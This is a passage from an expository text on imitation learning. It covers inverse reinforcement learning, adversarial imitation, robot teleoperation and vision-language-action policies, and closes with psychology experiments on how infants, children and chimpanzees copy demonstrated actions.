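For a driver, φ₁ could be 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ could be 1 whenever the car is in the right lane. Let μᵢ be the expected total of feature i over a trip, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is then w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ. A learner with the same totals as the expert has the same expected return, whatever the weights are. If its totals are within a distance ε of the expert's and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε.

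The algorithm finds such a learner as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to maximise the reward with those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is at most ε.

At the end, either a person picks one of the policies or the computer mixes them at random in proportions that bring the average totals close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also proved that with

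m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, the result is within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 5%, that comes to about 19,000 demonstrations, for an error of up to a tenth of the maximum possible return.

The algorithm needed far less demonstration data in practice. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learner imitated all five. In the "nice" style, the person and the learned policy both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The person never hit another car, and the policy almost never did. In the "nasty" style, the person hit as many cars as possible, and so did the learner. A person chose the final policy for each style by looking at the candidates, so the test doesn't show how well the fully automatic version would have worked.

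The learned weights mostly made sense. In one style, however, the person stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the learned reward gave a small positive weight to collisions, although the person had been indifferent to them. The policy still drove like the person, and the guarantee covers only the policy's performance.

The same team had tried this algorithm on the real helicopter before developing the method for estimating an intended flight. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, used a reward with 24 features, such as errors in position and sudden changes in the controls. But the weights that the algorithm produced along the way often led to policies that were unsafe to fly. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees one good policy at the end but not the safety of the others. Unsafe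 policies are a bigger problem on a real helicopter than in a driving simulator, where a crash does no damage.

The team therefore adjusted the weights by hand wherever the helicopter's flying differed most from the pilot's. For example, they increased the penalty for changing the controls when the helicopter oscillated during flips that the pilot had flown without oscillating. Inverse reinforcement learning thus helped mainly by showing the engineers which weights to change. The helicopter later flew twelve steep sideways circles with an average position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots could keep up that standard for one or two circles at most.

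### Maximum entropy

Many different policies can have the same feature totals. A driver who takes the motorway half the time and the back roads the other half may have the same totals as one who always takes a road in between. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's totals and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids adding preferences that the demonstrations don't support. If the outcome of each action is certain, the distribution is

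P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) lists the feature totals along the path, θ contains the reward weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. This is the formula for noisily rational choice, with whole paths as the options.

Suppose there are three equally good routes to the airport, two of which share the first road. The formula gives each route a probability of one third. If we instead applied noisily rational choice separately at each junction, the driver would have a 50% chance of taking the shared road and would then choose between its two branches. Those two routes would get 25% each and the third would get 50%, although all three are equally good.

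To learn the weights, the computer compares the demonstrated totals with the totals the formula predicts. If taxi drivers cover 70% of their miles on motorways and the formula predicts 50%, the computer raises the weight for motorways. It stops when the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments, and the reward had 22 features, including road types, speeds and turns. Given the start and end of a new trip, the method's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver actually took. The fastest route covered 72.4%, and the junction-by-junction model covered up to 77.7%. The advantage over the junction model was statistically significant but small. The researchers had excluded about 30% of the trips for being too short,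 too circular or too noisy.

For larger problems, researchers replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the method from small grid worlds to simulated robots with continuous movements.

### Matching the expert without naming a reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon took this a step further in 2016, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method doesn't need a list of features and doesn't produce a final reward. It trains two networks against each other:

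1. The policy acts in the environment, and the computer records the states it visits and its actions there.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability D that a pair of state and action came from the expert.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. A common reward for this is −log(1 − D).

If the discriminator gives a state-action pair a 90% chance of being the expert's, the policy receives a reward of 2.3, and at 10% it receives about 0.1. As the policy improves, the differences between its behavior and the expert's become subtler. If training succeeds completely, the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, equally often. The discriminator then can't distinguish the two, so D is one half everywhere and every action receives the same reward.

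Unlike behavioural cloning, this method penalises the policy for drifting into situations the expert never encountered, because the discriminator detects them easily. However, the learner has to practise, often for a very long time, so researchers tested the method in simulation. A finished discriminator also can't guide a robot in a different building, whereas a correct reward could.

Researchers have since used the same game on language models. The providers of the largest models often show customers the answers but not the probabilities behind each word, which rules out the usual kind of on-policy distillation. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ye, Dong and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish a small model's answers from GPT-5's, and trained the small model to fool it. An automatic judge rated their 14-billion-parameter model's chat answers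 as comparable to GPT-5's, though this does not mean the small model can do everything GPT-5 can.

### One route, two rewards

A reward is more useful than a copied policy only if it is the right reward, and a demonstration is often not enough to tell whether it is. Suppose a pilot flies a drone to a landing pad. The direct route is 300 metres long and crosses a busy car park, but the pilot always takes a 500-metre route along the river.

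The pilot may dislike flying over people, so Reward A deducts 1 point per 100 metres flown and 5 points for crossing a crowd. Or she may like the river, so Reward B also deducts 1 point per 100 metres but adds 5 points for following the river. One day the car park is closed, and there is a festival on the riverbank.

| Day and route | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, direct | −8 | −3 |
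| Normal day, river | −5 | 0 |
| Festival, direct | −3 | −3 |
| Festival, river | −10 | 0 |

On a normal day, the river route scores 3 points more than the direct route under both rewards. The maximum entropy formula, which allows for pilot mistakes, therefore gives the river route the same 95% probability under each, and watching a thousand more normal flights would not show which reward is right. But on the day of the festival, a drone with reward A takes the direct route, while a drone with reward B flies over the crowd.

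*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this ambiguity as fundamental. One remedy is to watch the pilot in several environments. If we see her fly on the day of the festival, we can tell the two rewards apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version of this for experts who choose somewhat randomly, as in the maximum entropy model. If the expert pursues the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, we can recover the reward up to a constant. In practice, somebody has to find or build those environments, and the proof assumes that we know how the expert's choices depend on the reward.

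### Goals and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann attacked that last assumption in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. What a person does depends on what the person wants and on how well the person pursues it. We only observe the result, and we can always split it up in several ways. If a pilot drifts three metres during a flip, at least four explanations fit:

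- He wants to stay in place and isn't quite able to.
- He is a perfect pilot who wants to drift exactly three metres.
- He wants the opposite of what he seems to want and is perfectly bad at getting it.
- He wants nothing, and his hands simply move that way.

The last three explanations sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't, in general, rule them out by choosing the simplest explanation. The absurd explanations can be about as simple as any that fits, because "he wants to do exactly what he does" needs no account of human error. A realistic account of a person's goals and weaknesses is likely to be more complicated.

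Observing the pilot in more environments doesn't solve this problem either. A pilot who wants the opposite of what a competent pilot wants, and always fails to get it, behaves exactly like the competent pilot in every environment. The difference matters if a robot adopts the inferred goal and pursues it competently.

We therefore have to bring in assumptions from outside the demonstrations, as people do all the time. Even infants appear to distinguish what someone is trying to do from what happens. The helicopter team brought in such an assumption when it told the algorithm that a flip should stay in one place and counted slow drift as an error. The recordings didn't show that the drift was unintended, but the pilot could say so. It is harder to do this for goals that people can't easily put into words, and those are also the goals for which we most need demonstrations.

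Another option is to model people's mistakes explicitly, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. If we assume that people choose rationally apart from random slips, we conclude that this person prefers doughnuts. If the model includes temptation, the same walk can be evidence that they prefer the café. But the model has to include the right weakness, and Skalse and Abate argue that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex to model perfectly.

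An inferred reward is also difficult to check, because we can't look up a person's true one. Language models make this easier, since researchers can choose the reward a model trains on and then see whether they can recover it from the model's output. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2025), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tried this with models trained to avoid toxic text. Their best recovered reward predicted human preferences correctly more than 80% of the time, but they found that different rewards could explain the same model.

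## Teaching robot arms by remote control

A person can teach a robot arm by operating it remotely while a computer records the movements, a method called teleoperation. The movements are recorded as commands for the robot's own motors, so a policy can learn to copy them without working out the goal behind them. Researchers have used this method to teach robots to insert batteries, fold laundry and tidy kitchens. Like other forms of behavioural cloning, it suffers from compounding error. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from changing what the policy predicts and what it trains on.

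### From the operator's hands to a recording

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents ALOHA, a two-armed robot that cost less than $20,000 to build. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand. Each leader controls a larger "follower" arm with matching joints, so when the operator bends a leader's elbow by 20 degrees, the follower's elbow also bends by 20 degrees. Engineers were already using such pairs of arms to handle hazardous material in 1953.

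Suppose the operator is teaching ALOHA to put a battery into a TV remote. She picks up the battery and pushes it in with one hand while pressing down on the remote with the other, because the spring in the slot would otherwise push the remote away. The computer stores the images from four cameras and the joint positions of all the arms fifty times a second. The policy will learn to predict the leaders' positions (the action) from the images and the followers' positions (the observation).

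The leaders' positions also contain information about force. If the operator closes the leader's gripper to 1 centimetre and the battery is 1.4 centimetres thick, the follower's fingers stop at the battery, but the motor keeps pushing towards 1 centimetre. The fingers squeeze harder when the difference between the two positions is larger. If the computer used the followers' positions as the actions instead, the robot would learn to rest its fingers on the battery without gripping it.

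The high recording rate also helps the operator. In one study, six participants took an average of 20 seconds to thread a zip tie when the follower arms received 50 commands a second, and 33 seconds when they received 5.

The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations for most tasks, each lasting 8 to 14 seconds. That is about ten minutes of data, but collecting it took 30 to 60 minutes because the operator made mistakes and had to put the objects back each time.

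### Why the policy predicts many actions at once

Zhao and colleagues trained a policy called ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) on these recordings. ACT predicts a chunk of actions at once instead of a single action. A chunk of 100 actions covers the next two seconds of movement for both arms.

A ten-second task has 500 time steps, so a policy that predicts one action at a time makes 500 predictions, while one that predicts chunks of 100 actions makes 5. Predicting two seconds of movement is harder than predicting one step, but there are far fewer points at which one mistake can lead to another.

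Chunks also help with pauses. Suppose the operator always waits one second before pushing the battery in. The recording then contains about 50 nearly identical images, and the correct next action is to hold still for all but the last. A policy that predicts one action from the current image will hold still and receive the same image again, so it may never move. A two-second chunk that starts anywhere in the pause includes the push.

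In simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, probably in part because a robot carrying out a long chunk can't react to anything new. ACT reduces this problem by predicting a new chunk at every step. The chunks overlap, so at each step the robot carries out a weighted average of their predictions for that moment. This averaging added about 3 percentage points to the success rate.

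People also do the same task slightly differently each time. When the operator passes a piece of tape from one gripper to the other in mid-air, for example, the handover point varies. During training, a second network therefore compresses each demonstrated chunk into a short code for its "style", and the policy receives this code along with the observation. When the robot works on its own, the code is fixed at zero, which stands for an average style. In simulation, removing this addition cut the success rate after training on human demonstrations from 35.3% to 2%. Removing it made almost no difference when a program supplied the demonstrations, because the program did not vary.

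On the real robot, the researchers tested ACT 25 times per task. It inserted the battery in 96% of attempts, put a shoe on a mannequin's foot in 92%, opened a zip-lock bag in 88% and opened a small cup in 84%. It hung up a piece of tape in 64% and threaded a velcro tie through its loop in only 20%. The black tie was hard to see against the black table, and an error of a few millimetres in the first grasp grew in later steps. The best of the earlier methods never completed any of the six tasks. The objects always started along the same 15-centimetre line, so we can't judge from these results how ACT would do in somebody's kitchen.

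### Several good ways to do a task

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which a robot has to push a T-shaped block into place. The robot can get behind the block by going round it on the left or on the right. A policy that averages the two routes goes straight into the block.

A diffusion policy learns to turn random numbers into a plausible sequence of actions, much as image generators turn random pixels into a picture. Training works as follows:

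1. The computer takes a recorded sequence of actions, A, and the observation O that preceded it.
2. It adds random noise ε to the actions. The amount of noise varies from one example to the next.
3. The network receives O, the noisy actions and the noise level j, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(O, A + ε, j)‖², where ε̂ is its prediction.

To act, the robot starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this until a clean sequence of actions remains. Chi and colleagues used 100 noise levels in training but only 10 steps on the real robot, which together took about a tenth of a second.

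The network still trains with a squared penalty, which normally leads to averaging. It avoids this problem because its input includes the noisy actions. Suppose a single number describes the route, −1 for left and +1 for right, and the operator took each equally often. The current noisy value is 0.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the value could easily have come from either route, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.29. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the value almost certainly came from +1, and the average is 0.997. The prediction therefore moves from the middle to one side as the noise shrinks. If the noisy value were −0.3, the prediction would move to the left instead.

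The policy also has to keep to the route it chooses. If it chose each action separately, it could switch between left and right and jitter in front of the block. A diffusion policy generates a sequence of actions together, and the robot carries out part of it before the policy generates the next. In the block-pushing task, the diffusion policy learned both routes and followed only one on each attempt. Two other methods favoured one side, and a third failed to settle on either. Across 15 simulated and real tasks, Chi and colleagues report an average improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier methods.

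### Vision-language-action models

ACT learns each task from scratch, apart from some general image processing. It can't pick up a plate unless someone has demonstrated how, and it takes no instructions. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model extended to output robot movements. The vision-language model has already learned from the web to answer questions about images. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built to work in homes it had not trained in.

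The company had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from robots fixed to tables, laboratory tasks, labelled images and other sources. The model learned to predict all of this data, including the robots' movements, as a sequence of tokens, the units in which language models process text. In the second stage, the researchers concentrated on housework and added a smaller network, the action expert, which generates chunks of movement by a method closely related to diffusion.

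If someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the model first writes a smaller task, such as "pick up the cup", and then generates the movements for it:

P(subtask, actions | observation, command) = P(subtask | observation, command) × P(actions | observation, subtask)

The last term does not include the original command, so the model can learn how to pick up a cup from a robot that was doing a different task. To teach the first part, experts gave demonstrations in words, choosing each subtask in turn while the robot carried it out using the policy it had already learned.

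Black and colleagues tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data, on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. They report consistent success, but their score was the average share of steps completed over ten attempts, so a robot that put away half the dishes scored about 50%.

To find out what made this possible, they trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations while keeping the number of training samples the same. Performance in mock homes generally improved with more locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Removing the data from other robots made the model considerably worse. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about kinds of objects missing from the robot data.

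### How many demonstrations a robot needs

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared four policies on an arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The robot had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. One person recorded the demonstrations, and every policy trained on the same sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200. ACT and the diffusion policy started from scratch. π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, had already trained on data from other robots. The study includes 1,340 scored attempts, and these are the success counts for the main versions:

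| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/40 (3%) | 16/40 (40%) | 2/40 (5%) | 0/20 (0%) |
| 25 | 11/40 (28%) | 28/40 (70%) | 4/40 (10%) | 6/20 (30%) |
| 50 | 18/40 (45%) | 27/40 (68%) | 21/40 (53%) | 25/50 (50%) |
| 100 | 37/40 (93%) | 30/40 (75%) | 14/40 (35%) | 6/30 (20%) |
| 200 | 35/40 (88%) | 29/40 (73%) | 15/40 (38%) | 12/30 (40%) |

π0.5's earlier training gave it a large advantage when there were few demonstrations. ACT did at least as well with 100 or more, but there were too few attempts to tell whether the small differences there are real.

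In the recordings, ACT's gripper usually closed beside the ball after training on 12 demonstrations. With 25 and 50, it reached the ball more often than not but frequently lost its grip. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts and nearly always delivered it. π0.5 reached the ball reliably after 25 demonstrations, but even with 200 it often failed to hold on to the ball.

π0.5's results may have levelled off after 25 demonstrations because it needed longer training, so more demonstrations might still help. Cowling trained each policy for the same number of steps whatever the amount of data, so policies saw each example fewer times when there were more of them. π0.5 went through the data about 31 times with 12 demonstrations, but only about twice with 200. Cowling also tested π0.5 in dimmer light than ACT.

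Some policies failed because they never started moving the arm. At the start of the demonstrations, the operator stayed still for a median of 2.8 seconds. The diffusion policy predicted only 1.6 seconds ahead, so at the start of most demonstrations the correct prediction was to stay still for all 1.6 seconds. The arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle time from the recordings, it failed to start in 15 of 150 (the table shows these later results). SmolVLA, which trained on the uncut recordings, never started in 94 of 200 attempts. This largely explains why its success rate fell after 50 demonstrations, since it still did well when it started.

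ACT predicted 3.3 seconds ahead, long enough to include the first movement, and it always started moving. π0.5 also always started, but it predicted only about as far ahead as SmolVLA, so how far ahead a model predicts can't be the whole explanation.

The method used to adapt π0.5 to the new arm mattered even more. When Cowling trained the whole action expert, π0.5 succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts. With a method that adjusted only 0.07% of the model's weights, it succeeded in 4 of 110. One model trained with this second method at ten times the learning rate succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, so the method may only have needed better settings. Someone who had tried only the second method with its standard settings could easily have concluded that π0.5 doesn't work on this arm.

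The study covers one task, one arm and ten arrangements of the balls, all within the area the demonstrations covered. Ten attempts are also a poor measure of how well a policy performs. When Cowling tested a trained model twice on the same ten arrangements, the number of successes differed by 2 on average.

### Corrections and practice

More demonstrations can't easily teach a robot to work faster than its operator. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, therefore let a successor of π0.5 practise. The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and then on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. After that, the researchers repeated these steps one or more times:

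1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds.
3. The computer uses these predictions to label the robot's actions as good or bad, and the policy trains on all of them, with the label as an extra input.

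The reward behind this is simple. Every step costs 1 point, success ends the costs, and failure brings a large penalty. An action's advantage is then

advantage = steps predicted before − steps predicted after − steps taken

Suppose the value function predicts that the espresso will take another 3,000 steps, or one minute. After 50 steps, it predicts 2,900. The advantage is 3,000 − 2,900 − 50 = 50, so the robot has saved 50 steps, or one second. If the robot fumbles the coffee holder during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 3,500, the advantage is −550. Actions above a threshold receive the label "Advantage: positive", and the others "Advantage: negative". When the robot later works on its own, its input always contains the positive label, so it produces the kind of actions that went with that label in training.

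This way, the policy can learn from bad attempts without copying them. Discarding them would waste much of the data, though it would be simpler. The operator's corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that an expert corrects well.

The operator's takeovers follow Human-Gated DAgger. Amin and colleagues found them useful for correcting large mistakes but doubted that they would be enough on their own. Takeovers disrupt the robot's work, operators vary in how well they correct it, and their corrections do little to fix subtler problems such as slowness. The robot's own attempts provide information about these subtler problems, because the value function can detect when one way of folding a shirt is quicker than another.

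The test tasks were much longer than inserting a battery. The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso, 500 to fold a button-up shirt and 600 to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box. On the espresso task and the laundry task with varied garments, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and at least halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours, and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. However, the laundry run covered only one new home, and each task had its own round of practice. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning on real robots to improve how they handle objects.

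### Demonstrators with different bodies

An ALOHA operator moves the leader arm until the follower arm does what she wants, and the computer records commands that the follower can carry out. She thus does much of the translation between her body and the robot's. If she did the task with her own hands, the computer would have to do this translation. Roboticists call the difficulty of translating between different bodies the correspondence problem.

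Copying the operator's joint angles doesn't work. Suppose her upper arm is 30 centimetres long and her forearm, up to the palm, is 25. If she holds her upper arm straight ahead and bends her elbow 90 degrees to the side, her palm is 30 centimetres forward and 25 to the side. A robot with two 40-centimetre segments and the same joint angles would put its gripper 40 centimetres forward and 40 to the side, about 18 centimetres from the right place.

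A common solution is to copy the hand's path and calculate the joint angles that take the gripper there, as *A Comparison of Policy Search in Joint Space and Cartesian Space* (2019) explains. In this example, the robot has to bend its elbow by about 122 degrees, so it can't reach the point if its elbow only bends to 110 degrees. Even when the robot can reach every point on the path, it may have to swing its joints a long way between two neighbouring points. An arm with extra joints can often avoid this by holding its gripper in place while it rearranges the rest of the arm, but simpler arms can't. Copying the hand's path also isn't enough if the robot's gripper has a different shape and has to grasp the object differently.

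It therefore helps to know the robot's limits during the demonstration. *Guided Learning from Demonstration for Robust Transferability* (2023) presents a method that prevents the demonstrator from making movements the target robot can't reproduce. *FeasibleCap* (2026) gives people similar guidance in real time and tests whether the resulting recordings work only on the robot the guidance was for. The arm succeeded in 8 of 10 replays when the guidance was for that arm and in 7 of 10 when it was for a different one. In simulation, the second arm succeeded in 8 of 10 replays of movements recorded with guidance for the first. However, both arms have seven joints and similar reach, so these results provide little evidence about a robot with a very different body. The robots also only replayed recorded movements, which is easier than learning a policy that can adapt to a new situation.

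Ordinary videos of people would be a far larger source of demonstrations, but they contain no motor commands or measurements of grip force. *KnowDemo* (2026) distinguishes two common ways of using these videos. Some researchers train policies partly on the videos, usually together with robot data. Others extract an explicit description of things such as the goal and how the objects move, and have the robot plan its own movements from that description.

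*Do as I Do* (2026) presents a system that turns everyday video from a single camera into movements for a robot arm and a hand with several fingers. It reconstructs how the person's hand and the object move, then converts the hand's movements into ones the robot can perform. The paper describes it as the first complete system to get from an internet video to a real robot hand doing the task. The paper also notes that today's robots still depend mainly on data from teleoperation and simulated practice, whereas children easily learn to do things by watching.

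## How children copy, and agents built to copy like them

A cloned policy copies whatever is in its training data, even an operator's hesitation. Children also learn a great deal by copying, but they leave some things out, and psychologists have for decades studied what they omit. Infants sometimes seem to consider why an adult did something in an odd way, while older children copy steps that are visibly useless. Engineers have since built agents modelled on this learning, including one that follows a guide and remembers the route, and robots that copy a goal instead of a movement.

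### Switching on a lamp with the forehead

In 1988, Andrew Meltzoff published an experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult lean forward and switch on a light-box with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same, although they could have used their hands. No infant in the control group tried it.

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the experiment in 2002 with one change. For 14 of the infants, the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands while she touched the lamp with her forehead. For the other 13, her hands were free. Later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. The infants in both groups also touched the lamp with their hands.

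Gergely and colleagues called this rational imitation. If the adult could have used her hands but didn't, using her forehead must have some advantage. If her hands were full, she had no better option, so an infant with free hands has no reason to copy her.

The formula for noisily rational choice gives the same result. Suppose an infant considers two hypotheses equally likely: using the head is 2 points better than using the hand, or 2 points worse. With β = 1, an adult with free hands would use her head 88% of the time under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second, so seeing her do it raises the probability of the first from 50% to 88%. An adult holding a blanket would use her head under both hypotheses, so the probability stays at 50%. Infants presumably don't calculate this, but the example shows why they could learn more from the same movement when the adult's hands are free.

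The percentages come from small groups, 9 of 13 infants and 3 of 14. If two of the nine had used only their hands, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* reports on a replication by researchers in Leipzig, who attribute the difference to distraction. An infant who is looking at a blanket may take in less of what the adult does with her head.

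*Rationality or Resonance?* (Sperotto, 2012) contrasts rational imitation with motor resonance, an explanation based on the infant's own body. Paulus, Bekkering and others propose that watching an action activates the infant's own plans for similar actions. Infants support themselves with their hands when they bend forward, so they can match the movement of an adult whose hands rest on the table more easily than that of an adult clutching a blanket.

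The original experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the blanket simultaneously changed the adult's options, her posture and what there was to look at.

### A pointless step in plain view

Psychologists distinguish between imitation, which is copying how somebody does something, and emulation, which is getting the same result in one's own way. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) tested when chimpanzees and children use each.

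The experimenters built two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. A person removed a bolt on top of the box, pushed a stick into the hole underneath and hit a barrier, which achieved nothing. She then opened a door at the front, inserted the same stick and pulled out a reward. With the transparent box, anyone could see that the stick in the top hole never got near the tube containing the reward.

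Twelve chimpanzees aged 2 to 6, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged 3 and 4, at nurseries in Scotland, worked with both boxes. Half of each group started with the opaque one. Each participant saw three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two. Horner and Whiten then counted how many of the participant's stick insertions went into the useless top hole. These are the medians:

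| Starting box | Chimpanzees, opaque | Chimpanzees, transparent | Children, opaque | Children, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 59% | 6% | 71% | 80% |
| Transparent | 8% | 0% | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see what it did, but mostly skipped it when they could. Those that started with the transparent box also mostly skipped the step on the opaque one, apparently because they remembered it was useless. In separate tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, and avoided rakes blocked by a clear panel. They therefore understood enough to recognise that the barrier made the top hole pointless.

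The children used the top hole just as much with either box. In a pilot study, other children had said they thought the game was about copying. Horner and Whiten therefore had the experimenter tell the children to do whatever they thought necessary and then leave the room. A hidden camera recorded them copying her anyway. They typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which removed the evidence that they had copied her.

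A human gave all the demonstrations, which weakens the comparison because only the children were watching a member of their own species. However, *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports the same contrast in later studies, where children and adults in several cultures copied pointless steps while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans left out the steps they recognised as irrelevant.

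### When the adult says not to copy

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour and tried hard to stop it. They first trained 63 children, aged 3 to 5, to spot useless actions. For example, the experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. He then asked the children which actions he "had to do" and which were silly, and praised them when they said the feather tapping was silly.

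Immediately afterwards, he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle object, again with some useless actions, and left the room. The children could get the turtle out however they liked. They still performed the useless actions far more often than 62 other children who had not seen a demonstration, with odds 5, 22 and 147 times higher on the three objects. Children who had done best in the training copied just as much as the others.

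Lyons and colleagues then told the children that the experiment was over and gave them a prize. While packing up, the experimenter acted worried that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check quickly. Over-imitation did not fall significantly on two of the objects. It fell on the third, but the children still operated the useless mechanism four times as often as children who had never seen a demonstration.

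The experimenter warned another 29 children that he might do something silly, like using the feather, and told them, "Only do the things you have to do." They copied about as much as the children in the first experiment. With 29 children split between two objects, the study could have missed a moderate reduction in copying, but the warning clearly didn't stop it.

The children copied what happened to an object, but not every detail of the movement that caused it. On one object, the experimenter turned a metal basket using an awkward handle close to its axis. Of the children who copied this useless action, 78% chose an easier place to grip the basket.

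### Why children copy steps that don't help

Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as part of how the object works. This usually helps. For example, a child can't see why a parent holds a button on the washing machine for three seconds, but can start the machine by copying the whole procedure. However, the child sometimes comes to believe that a step is necessary when it does nothing.

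To test this, they showed the same 29 children a puzzle object made of two halves. The experimenter did something useless to one half and took the turtle out of the other. The children copied the useless action much more often when a connector joined the halves than when a gap separated them. A mistaken belief that the action was needed explains this well, because even young infants expect that one object must touch another to affect it. If the children had copied only because they enjoyed it, the gap should have made no difference.

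In *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture*, Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011) later found that children kept over-imitating even when it put them at a disadvantage, but mainly copied actions that looked intentional.

Mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because children also over-imitate with objects they understand. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, which used familiar objects, 62% of the children copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children did so more. Children who had copied an action rated it as more irrational than non-copiers did, which is hard to explain if they had thought it necessary. Adults also copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, although adults should be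 better at working out what a tool does.

These children and adults may have been following a norm. Guests clink glasses before they drink, and a child can copy them without believing that the clink is needed for drinking. As Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain, a child who sees a step as a norm will expect everyone to follow it and will see skipping it as a mistake. In some experiments, children did protest when a puppet skipped the useless step.

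*Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and did not interact socially with the person they copied. This counts against another possible explanation, that children copy to please the adult or to join in. It is consistent with the norm explanation, since people can learn how something is done by watching a stranger.

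György Gergely and Gergely Csibra also proposed a theory called natural pedagogy. Adults mark their teaching by making eye contact, saying the child's name or speaking in a special tone. Csibra and Gergely argue that infants are sensitive to these signals and take what follows as general knowledge that the adult means them to learn. On this account, infants in the lamp experiment understood from the adult's signals that there was something to learn, and her free hands suggested that it was the use of the forehead. The theory predicts less copying when nobody is teaching, and infants in a later study by Király, Csibra and Gergely did copy the head action less after watching an adult who did not address them. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* shows that people older than infants over-imitate even without these signals.

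How much children copy also depends on the design of the task. In Horner and Whiten's study, the useless step and the useful one used the same stick, which may have made the useless step look more plausible. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* describes an earlier experiment in which more children left out the useless step when the two steps used different tools. The useless step was circling a bottle with a string, and the useful one was hooking a reward out of the bottle with a pipe cleaner.

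The explanations are compatible, and each seems to fit some situations better. Children have good reason to assume that an adult knows more than they do about an unfamiliar device, but when the device is familiar, they are more likely to be copying for social reasons. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found a similar division within one task. Children at first copied friendly and unfriendly demonstrators equally, and preferred the friendly ones only after learning that there was more than one solution.

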